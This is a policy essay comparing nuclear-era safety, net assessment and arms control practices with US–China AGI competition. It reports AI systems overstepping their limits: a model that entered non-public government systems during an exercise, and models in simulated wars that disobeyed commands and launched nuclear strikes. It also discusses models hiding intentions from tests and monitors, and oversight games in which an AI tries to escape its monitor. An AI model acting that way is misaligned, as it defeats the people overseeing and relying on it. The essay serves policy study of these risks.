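In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and asks how the United States or China might gain or lose power as a result. He proposes five mechanisms: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects of AGI. He also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into power by using it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost.

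Stokes therefore includes loss of control in the comparison, whereas the known subjects of Marshall's 1973 program did not include nuclear accidents. But he treats it as something that shifts power between the two countries. If a runaway system hurt both equally, an analyst looking only for shifts in power would miss the disaster. Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. That might restore the balance, but Americans would then be running a powerful system they had not built and might not know how to control.

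Other recent studies leave out the danger. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies competing over AGI to find when an early lead becomes permanent. In some simulations the follower catches up, but in others the leader's profits pay for more hardware and wider use improves its technology, until the follower has no chance. Sytsma finds that a follower does much better if it acts while the gap is small. But the model assumes that AGI works reliably and, as Sytsma states, excludes loss of control. A government that followed the advice to act early could take on considerable extra risk that the results don't show.

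In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could change deterrence, the resources behind national power, and governments' understanding of their rivals. They do not include loss of control among these three pathways. They argue that national security officials need technical information from AI companies, as Cold War strategists needed it from nuclear scientists.

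The old division of labor between people who study the rivalry and people who study safety seems to be returning. One exception is *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), co-written by James Baker, who succeeded Marshall as director of net assessment. It argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI systems and rival powers stay on stable enough terms to make that possible. Each condition depends on the other, so an analyst can't settle the military balance first and leave control for later. However, this argument recommends what to do as well as diagnosing the problem, and Marshall had wanted net assessment only to diagnose.

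### A joint-risk example

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to race or be careful with their next system. A developer that races has a 4 percent chance of a loss of control that harms both of them. A careful developer has a 1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control is:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − A's risk) × (1 − B's risk)

Suppose also that a careful developer's system scores 100 on some measure of capability and a racing developer's system scores 120. All of these numbers are invented.

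| Choices | A's score | B's score | Lead | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 100 | 100 | None | 2.0% |
| A races, B is careful | 120 | 100 | A by 20 | 5.0% |
| A is careful, B races | 100 | 120 | B by 20 | 5.0% |
| Both race | 120 | 120 | None | 7.8% |

An analyst who compares only capabilities will report a tie in both the first and last rows, although the risk is nearly four times as high in the last. In the middle rows, the analyst will report that one developer is ahead but miss that the careful developer faces the same 5 percent risk as its rival, most of it from the rival's system.

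The risk can also change what each developer should do. Suppose a developer with a lead gains 1 unit and the other loses 1 unit. Racing then gains a developer 1 unit whatever the other does, because it either takes the lead or avoids falling behind. Racing also adds about 3 percentage points to the total risk. If each developer would lose 20 units from a loss of control, that extra risk adds about 0.6 units to its expected loss, which is less than the 1 unit it gains, so both race. Neither ends up ahead, as would also be true if both had been careful, but each one's expected loss from a loss of control has risen from 0.4 units to 1.6.

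If a loss of control would do each of them 50 units of harm, the extra risk adds about 1.5 units of expected harm, and both do better by being careful. Below about 34 units of harm, being careful is no longer the better choice. The value of a lead and the harm from a disaster probably rise together, since a system powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces would also be very dangerous to its owner if it escaped control.

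Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler assumption in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, both countries suffer a fixed loss if either one speeds up, so a country whose rival is already racing can't reduce the danger by holding back. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one. Two racing countries are more dangerous in the example, and A can still cut the total risk from 7.8 to 5.0 percent by being careful while B races.

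The result also depends on whether the two risks are independent. If both developers use the same flawed safety method, they might fail in exactly the same circumstances. The total is then the higher of the two individual risks, which is 4 percent if either or both race and 1 percent if neither does. This lowers the total, but A's caution then gives it no protection if B races, as in the fixed-cost model. If the two failures could never happen together, the total would be 8 percent if both race, 5 percent if one does and 2 percent if neither does, almost the same as with independent risks.

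Worse, one developer's racing could make the other's system more dangerous, for instance by pressuring the other developer to skip tests. If each developer's risk rises from 4 to 6 percent when both race, the total is 11.6 percent. The total also rises with the number of developers. Five careful ones have a combined risk of 4.9 percent, about the same as one that races and one that is careful, so comparing only the top two could miss much of the danger.

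### What the rival believes

Asking how a rival sees the balance carries over to AI with the least change. The best evidence about Soviet views came from interviews in the early 1990s, too late to affect the competition, but analysts can now read much of what Chinese officials, companies and scholars write about AI. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI community does not treat it as the main goal the way Silicon Valley does, and may never do so. If CNAS is right, Americans who assume that China must be racing for AGI are making the mistake that Team B called mirror-imaging.

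Analysts also need to know how dangerous the rival thinks AI is. In the example, a developer that expects 20 units of harm from a loss of control will race, and one that expects 50 will be careful, even if their systems are identical. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, which they list as a limitation of the model. It would be useful to know whether Chinese officials think American companies are careful, because if they don't, China could have a reason to hurry or to seek an agreement.

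Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) is a small sign that Chinese scholars follow the American debate about control. It is a commentary on the paper that Baker helped write, published three weeks after that paper. It raises the question of what "last strategic card" humanity should keep in reserve as the technology advances. This is weak evidence about official views, because one university center does not speak for the Chinese government.

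Governments and companies also don't always act like a single sensible person. Early in the Cold War, RAND analysts expected the Soviet Union to base its bombers deep in the interior, along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where they would be harder to attack. Instead, it kept using exposed runways it had already built near its borders. An analyst of AI companies would similarly want to know who can delay a release, what earns people promotions, and whether safety staff can overrule anyone. These questions apply to American and Chinese companies alike, and much of the information needed to answer them belongs to private firms.

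### Trends that may not last

Pruet and colleagues give an example of how AI could undermine the long-range forecasts that Marshall's office relied on. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the technology would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to use its new Columbia-class submarines for decades, and they are valuable mainly because they are hard to find. Submarines made the two-country nuclear example stable, so analysts who misjudged progress in sensors could misjudge the whole balance.

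An essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* makes the general point that AGI strategists won't have the time to adapt that nuclear strategists had. Having less time is a good reason to update forecasts more often, but not to stop collecting data. Analysts who have followed the same measures for years will find it easier to notice a sudden change.

CNAS recommends tracking what goes into AGI and when leading systems pass important thresholds. Sytsma would also track how quickly companies put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware, and how much their models improve through use. These all measure who is ahead or likely to stay ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) includes the automation of AI research itself among its recommended warning signs, which is more relevant to control. Measures of caution would also help, such as how long companies test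 a finished model and how often they delay a release because of the results. A shrinking lead and shrinking test times together would be a much worse sign than either alone.

### Estimating losses to both sides

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee could convert megatons into estimated deaths because earlier explosions had shown the effects of blast and fallout. Nobody has a similar conversion for AI. A loss of control might cause a few days of damage to computer networks or the end of humanity, depending on the system's goals.

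The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The risk of a terrorist attack on a power station can be divided into a threat (an attacker with the means and desire to do harm), a vulnerability (a weakness in the station's defenses) and a consequence (the resulting blackout). The first two factors are hard to separate when the risk is losing control of an AI system. Weak oversight is a vulnerability, but it may also be what allows the system to become a threat. An analyst who estimated the two separately and multiplied them could get a misleading answer.

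*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) offers a more practical way to include losses, at least for less extreme disasters. Jackson, who works at RAND, argues that countries should judge their success by what they gain from AI minus what they lose to accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose country A gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents, leaving 60. Country B starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses 15, leaving 75. B catches up ten years after A started, when each has accumulated 600 units, and then pulls ahead.

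This makes safety part of winning, which may appeal to officials who would otherwise ignore it. The approach works best when careless countries suffer the harm from their own accidents. Jackson compares AI risk to fire, which can start with one neglected campfire and spread to people who had nothing to do with it. B's precautions might limit the damage from A's accidents, but they wouldn't help much if A permanently lost control of a system that could overpower both countries. Jackson deliberately concentrates on futures between great abundance and catastrophe, so the worst case still needs a separate estimate.

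Scenarios are probably the best available method for assessing the worst case. RAND has already adapted the old war games to AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants work through a national security crisis connected with AGI with a simulated national security adviser. Such exercises can reveal what leaders would need to know and which decisions they have not thought about, but not how likely the crisis is.

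*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests a way to plan without that probability. It argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, and prepare in ways that would help whatever course AI takes. That makes sense when estimates are poor, but a government with a limited budget must still decide which disasters to prepare for first.

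### The Compton constant

Several industries have numerical safety limits, as nuclear weapon designers did with their one-in-a-million standard for accidents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites American limits of one in 100,000 per hour for fatal aircraft accidents and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. The paper proposes measuring a comparable quantity for AI, the Compton constant, which is the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system.

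Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote the paper, wants companies to calculate this number before they release such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for international safety rules.

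The name refers to the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues give the limit as three in 100,000 and The Guardian as one in three million, so these two recent versions differ by a factor of 90. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent recounts asking Hans Bethe about the figure in 2000, through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", which makes the name a poor fit for a number that companies are supposed to calculate rigorously.

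Tegmark also told the newspaper that his own calculations gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper's evidence comes from four games in which one AI model tried to supervise another:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides harmful behavior in a computer program, and another inspects it.
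- **Wargames:** one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether it got out.

The researchers measured how skill at each game improved with a model's general ability. They then calculated what would happen if people used a trusted model to supervise a somewhat stronger one, used that one to supervise a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90 percent of the time would work only 73 percent of the time.

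"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" considers a final system 400 points above the first supervisor on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models. With that gap, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 percent of the time. With the best number of supervision steps, supervision succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. Even the Debate result is poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

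The failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames are not good estimates of the real danger, even though they are close to Tegmark's 90 percent. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and pretending to escape is much easier than escaping. The narrator in Wargames kept reusing the same ideas, including a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma who appeared in 12 percent of the games. The models were also much less capable than those of late 2026. Engels and colleagues themselves say that estimating the Compton constant would require more realistic tests.

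The games are more useful for comparing types of oversight. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters got no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. A developer could use such results to choose a method of oversight without trusting the absolute figures. Barrett's fault tree was similarly more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting war.

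A limit for each system would also be incomplete, because companies keep building new ones. If control is at risk once every interval, and any failure is permanent, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50 percent is:

Half-life = interval × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of losing control each time. Suppose the two developers in the joint-risk example release new systems every six months. The half-life is about 4 years if both keep racing and about 17 years if both are always careful. Seventeen years is not very reassuring, so even careful developers would have to keep lowering their risk.

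### How small is small enough?

Adrian Kent became interested in Compton's number because of a dispute about a particle accelerator. Some physicists had calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million, and treated this as plainly safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths, which few people would accept for one experiment. He argued that matching ordinary limits on radiation hazards would require an annual risk no higher than about one in a million billion, even without counting future generations. The physicists' figure was an upper limit, so the real risk could have been far lower or zero.

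If a loss of control killed everyone, the 2 percent risk from two careful developers would amount to about 160 million expected deaths. Many losses of control would do far less harm, so a single limit for all of them would make little sense. The Army's planners faced the same problem in 1955 and set a looser limit on how often small accidental nuclear explosions could occur than on large ones.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Supporters of rapid AI development could reply that AI could bring much larger benefits, including cures for diseases that kill people every day. That is a fair reply, but AI developers, unlike the taxi driver, do not ask the people they put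 at risk.

Kent wanted people to agree on limits for acceptable risk well before an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. This part of the nuclear practice could carry over to AI now, even though the calculations can't. A company that sets its limit after spending billions on a system has an interest in finding the risk acceptable.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for measurement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in an interview quoted by Gresham College (2023). He wasn't sure it was easy to give a number, though, and his figure combined failures of AI with misuse by people. Two AI pioneers also disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the likely result of building superintelligence, while Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible. Experts disagree so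 much that a government could find one to support almost any limit.

### What tests could support a number?

Sandia's engineers could support a one-in-a-million figure by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure rates, because they understood why each part worked and because a fire doesn't adapt to get around a safety device such as a weak link.

Developers also use several safeguards, such as safety training, tests before release, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, but it is hard to argue that these fail independently. A system that can recognize a test and hide its intentions might defeat the training and the tests together, as the crash at Goldsboro defeated several of a bomb's safety mechanisms. Monitoring is also limited, because models can increasingly solve hard problems without showing the reasoning a monitor would check.

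Some parts of the problem can still be tested. As in tests of a weapon part, 3,000 unsuccessful attempts to get a model past a safeguard would give evaluators 95 percent confidence that the safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts of that kind. The result applies only to that model and similar attacks, so evaluators may have to repeat the test when the company releases a new version. It also assumes that the model tries as hard in the test as it would outside it.

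Safeguards that don't depend on a model's intentions should be easier to trust. Engineers can test whether a switch cuts a data center's power or internet connection. Such a switch is the closest equivalent to the weak link, though it wouldn't stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

Official evaluations could serve the same purpose for AI as Sandia's tests, which burned and crushed components, if governments had enough access and expertise. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to be able to judge AI systems without relying entirely on what companies tell them. It recommends tests that measure what they claim to measure, along with monitoring after release. These steps would provide better evidence about known dangers, but a system could pass every test and still fail in a way nobody had considered.

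Reactor safety shows how large that gap can be. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites claims that some reactors would fail only once in a million years of operation. Accidents had already happened after reactors worldwide had run for a total of about 15,000 years. If the claimed rate had been right for all of them, the chance of any such failure in that time would have been only about 1.5 percent. Accidents usually began in ways the engineers had not anticipated, even though they understood reactors far better than anyone understands advanced AI.

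### Counting incidents

AI incidents are now common enough to study. Jackson lists recent cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, leaked confidential information, hacked other agents inside a company and deleted companies' code. The OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident of 2026 was a more serious warning. Most of these failures were nowhere near causing a permanent loss of control, but Jackson uses Charles Perrow's argument about complex systems to predict that "normal AI accidents" will continue.

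The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of the danger. If reported incidents double in a year while the number of tasks given to agents triples, the rate per task has fallen by a third. Companies may also hide embarrassing failures, and a new law requiring them to report failures could make AI look more dangerous even if it isn't. Jackson adds that small failures can even be a good sign if people learn from them before a serious one happens.

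The American missile warning system had a better kind of record, because officers counted alarms by how far each one got. AI developers could do the same. Here is an invented year of records for 10 million long tasks:

| How far the failure got | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knowingly broke a rule | 2,000 | 0.02% of tasks |
| It got past the first monitor | 100 | 5% |
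| It reached computers outside the company | 4 | 4% |
| People could not regain control | 0 | Unknown |

If the share getting past the first monitor rose from 5 to 10 percent the next year, the developer would have a clear warning even without a disaster. Estimating the last step is still mostly guesswork. The statistical rule that Barrett and his colleagues used for leaders' responses to false alarms would put the chance of failing to stop the next escape at one in six, because there had been only four escapes so far. Four cases are too few for a useful estimate, and next year's agents may behave differently anyway.

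Many companies probably couldn't fill in such a table. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which Jackson cites, nearly a quarter of companies already using AI said they used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

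## Which safety and arms control practices carry over to AI?

Accident notices and exchanges about testing carry over to AI best, because rivals can begin both without agreeing on a limit or trusting each other much. Verified limits might carry over for very large training runs, which need chips that governments can track. Locks carry over worst because nobody designed them for a device that might work around them, though they can still restrain the people who use an AI system.

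### Locks and two-person rules

Permissive action links suited nuclear weapons because a stored warhead does nothing until someone arms it. It can't search for its unlock code or make another warhead. Engineers also knew the path an arming signal had to take, so they could put a lock across it. Similarly, the two-person rule relied on the fact that arming or launching a weapon took a few deliberate steps at which a second person could be present.

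The nearest AI counterpart to nuclear locks is a set of controls on a developer's own staff. A company could require two people to approve copying a model's weights, starting a large training run or connecting a system to new tools. This rule would help against thieves, careless engineers and hurried executives, who resemble the people those locks were meant to stop.

Some companies have committed to mechanisms for shutting down their AI models, including during training and internal use. The commitment is part of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The text doesn't specify who may order a shutdown, how fast it must work or whether a second person has to agree. The commitment also covers only operations within a developer's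 control, so it wouldn't apply to a stolen copy, or to a published model that others have altered to remove its safeguards, a risk the signers acknowledge.

The lock analogy fails because an AI system may itself act. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A two-person rule for staff might not have prevented this, because the staff may have followed every rule.

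*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues in which AI models in simulated wars disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The results are a poor guide to what a current system would do in a real command post, because the wars were imaginary and the models are well behind those of late 2026. But they do illustrate a kind of unauthorized use that Cold War locks did not have to deal with.

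Another difference is that a nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life and still deter an enemy, while an AI system is useful only when it is running. Suppose a company has 5,000 agents that each take 10,000 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is risky enough to need approval from two people. The company would have to handle 50,000 requests a day, which means 100,000 reviews. If a review takes two minutes, one person can do 240 in eight hours, so the company would need more than 400 reviewers. Many would probably start approving requests without much thought. The company could use a second AI system as the other reviewer, but two copies of the same model share the same faults, which was seldom true of two airmen responsible for a nuclear weapon.

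Locks still make sense between an AI system and a passive device, most clearly a nuclear weapon. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reports a broader understanding from the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first described it as covering any military decision that uses AI, but then spoke of "major" military operations, which would exclude many of those decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. For nuclear weapons, coded locks could enforce part of it. A warhead would stay inert whatever an AI system recommended, unless the system persuaded the people who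 held the codes.

### Independent safety review

Sandia's engineers could review the safety of nuclear weapons because they could burn and crush real parts and, from 1968, compare the results with numerical standards. They were only partly independent, because Sandia also helped design the weapons, and they had trouble getting anyone to act on their findings.

The AI counterpart is an outside evaluator who tests a model and can examine how the developer manages it. The Paris signers agreed to support such evaluations "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods and results. Governments promised confidential channels for employees to report dangers. These channels could matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons because private companies hold most of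 the information.

The main thing AI lacks is an agreed standard for failure. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. An evaluator can tell a company that its model behaves badly in a test, but the declaration sets no threshold at which the company must hold the model back. Sandia's engineers could base their arguments on Walske's one-in-a-million standard, even though it was hard to meet and harder to prove they had met.

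The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. A developer that accepts a slow outside review could therefore lose ground to a competitor that has made no such commitment. The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc counts six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list.

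### Hotlines and incident alerts

The Cold War hotline connected two governments that commanded their own forces. When President Johnson used it in 1967 to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying toward the USS *Liberty*, he knew their orders. A president might not know what a private company's AI system had been instructed to do. The company would usually learn of an incident first, and it might need days to work out what its system had done.

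American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, but Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The arrangement lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another official dialogue despite so many incidents. Xiao wants practical cooperation to continue alongside the competition.

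Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes it as a way to give notice of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept American chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was probably wise, since the chip dispute could easily have blocked everything else.

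Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the White House announced a channel for "SI" (super intelligence) incidents, while China's State Council announced one for "AI" incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The difference may not matter, since Trump uses the two terms for the same technology, but it would if one government expected warnings about any AI failure and the other only about failures of the most advanced systems.

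*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American announcement did not define "incident". Two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

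The Australian case shows how this could happen. Suppose a Chinese company's model had entered an American government database in the same way. American investigators would have seen an intruder from China. A quick message from Beijing, explaining that this had happened during an exercise and that the company had stopped the model, might have calmed them. But the company would have had to tell Beijing first, and Washington would have had to believe an explanation that a real spy would also give. An alert would therefore probably need to include evidence, such as records of what the model did.

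Under the 1971 accidents agreement, the country that made a mistake decided whether to report it. A better trigger for an AI alert would be an event both sides can observe, such as one country's AI system entering the other's computers without permission. The Paris signers took a small step in this direction by recognizing the value of a common way to classify incidents, including "AI control incidents", but they promised only to explore whether they need a mechanism for cooperation.

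Using the AI channel for routine business would also help. The nuclear risk reduction centers handled routine notices, so someone on duty always knew the procedure. If the AI channel is used only in emergencies, officials may not discover that it doesn't work until the first one.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

In 1962 John McNaughton could describe the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech partly because better locks don't make the weapons more powerful. Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the capabilities of the systems they make safer. Training a system to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for every purpose, including military ones. A rival can also learn from a test for dangerous abilities which abilities are within reach. Jeffrey Ding found a similar problem with complex nuclear locks.

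The earlier joint-risk example can show when sharing is worthwhile. Developers A and B are both racing, which normally gives each a 4 percent chance of losing control. A has found a method that halves its own risk to 2 percent, so the total risk is 5.9 percent. If A gives the method to B, the total falls to 4.0 percent. A should share if:

Harm to A × fall in total risk > value of the lead × chance that sharing gives B the lead

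Suppose a loss of control would do A 20 units of harm and B taking the lead would do it 1 unit. Sharing the method reduces A's expected harm from a loss of control by about 0.4 units. If the method also improves B's system so much that B is certain to take the lead, sharing harms A more than it helps. If there is only a 10 percent chance of that, the expected harm from B's lead is 0.1 units, so A should share.

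A second problem is that the method can lead B to race, even if it adds nothing to B's capability. Suppose a loss of control would harm B by 50 units, which was enough to keep B careful in the earlier example, where its risk was 1 percent. With the method, B's risk is 0.5 percent if it is careful and 2 percent if it races. Racing now adds only about 0.7 units of expected harm for a gain of 1 unit, so B races. Its risk doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent even though the method works as promised. A, which already has the method, has the same incentive to race.

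Rivals can still share safety methods, but it seems best to start with those that add least to capability, such as descriptions of past incidents, procedures for shutting a system down and ways to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. It is harder to decide whether to share tests, and harder still with training methods. It would also be better to pair any shared method with a commitment about how cautiously each side will use it.

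The US and China seem to be starting with the easier practices. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could slow even those.

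The public collection of tests planned in Paris would not require a deal with Beijing, because Chinese developers could download it. For the same reason, governments could not include anything they wanted to keep from a particular rival. Nobody has announced a procedure for deciding which safety methods are too useful to share. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, so officials will probably judge each method partly by who would gain more from it.

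### What could inspectors count?

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, see this as typical of nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. They know of no equivalent that would detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers can partly examine a model's internals, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

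Inspectors would therefore have to count the things that go into AI and infer the rest.

| What a treaty might limit | Could outsiders count it? | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Yes, mostly | Satellites already photograph them |
| New AI chips | Fairly well, because few companies can make them | American export licenses cover some sales; complete tracking is a proposal |
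| Chips already sold | Partly | Proposals combine sales records, power use, intelligence and inspections |
| Large training runs | Only with access to the chips | On-site monitoring is a proposal; reliable devices inside chips still need development |
| Better algorithms | No | Proposals rely on research bans and whistleblowers |
| Copies of a model | No | No established method |
| A company's internal use of its models | Not from outside | Companies can disclose it voluntarily |

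Arms control has long used satellite photography and on-site inspection, but nobody has yet shown that inspectors could reliably tell what AI chips are computing without exposing the owner's secrets.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted the rules for such a system. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their agreement would start with the United States and China and use pressure or rewards to bring in other countries. It has four main parts:

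1. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, and members would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22.
2. Members would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory.
3. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.
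4. Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

According to estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows, and training one of OpenAI's open models took about five times the limit. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

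A rough calculation shows what inspectors would face. If an H100 does about 10^15 useful calculations a second, and chips lose no speed by working together, the times to reach the two thresholds are:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,600 | Under 2 hours | 7 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours |

The limit of 16 chips would work fairly well against someone with a single group of that size, who would need about two years to break the ban. But someone with a hundred hidden groups of 16 could break it in a week by linking them efficiently, and someone with a large data center could do it in an afternoon. Occasional inspections were enough for New START because missiles take a long time to build, but AI would require constant monitoring by inspectors or their instruments.

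Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If the computing needed for a given result fell threefold each year, then three years from now a training run of 10^24 calculations could achieve what takes 27 times as many today. Scher and colleagues propose letting members change the thresholds and restricting research on algorithms, but a new algorithm may leave no evidence that satellites can detect. A company might also make progress without any forbidden training by using its existing models to do research.

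The draft is valuable mainly because it is specific enough to criticize. Like the large radars restricted by the ABM Treaty, AI chips are hard to make and fairly hard to hide, so it makes sense to restrict them. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, risking leaks of secrets and losing the United States' lead, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. They also think an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

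### Cooperation without limits

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit advanced AI. Because inspections would expose too many secrets, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest what they call an AI cartel instead. Leading governments and companies would set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI look different from civilian AI. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems or shut outsiders out of their markets.

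This could make military forces easier to assess, but it would do less to prevent loss of control, which could begin in a civilian system that met every standard. A cartel also needs the leading powers to join, and neither the United States nor China signed even the much weaker Paris Call.

Negotiations may be too slow as well. Fujimoto and Benz repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that AI could change substantially while diplomats were still discussing it. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring agreed limits.

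The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea worked well without limiting the number of ships, which is a good reply to the case against arms control, at least on accidents and misunderstandings. AI incidents are frequent enough that officials could learn within a year or two whether their notices were helping, as the navies did.

Incident notices would not slow AI development, however. American and Chinese companies could report every incident and keep racing, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons after 1971. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from the speed of AI development will still want limits on it.

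On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The American government had already made its objections clear in September, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". For now, the American government seems much more willing to exchange warnings with China than to accept inspectors.
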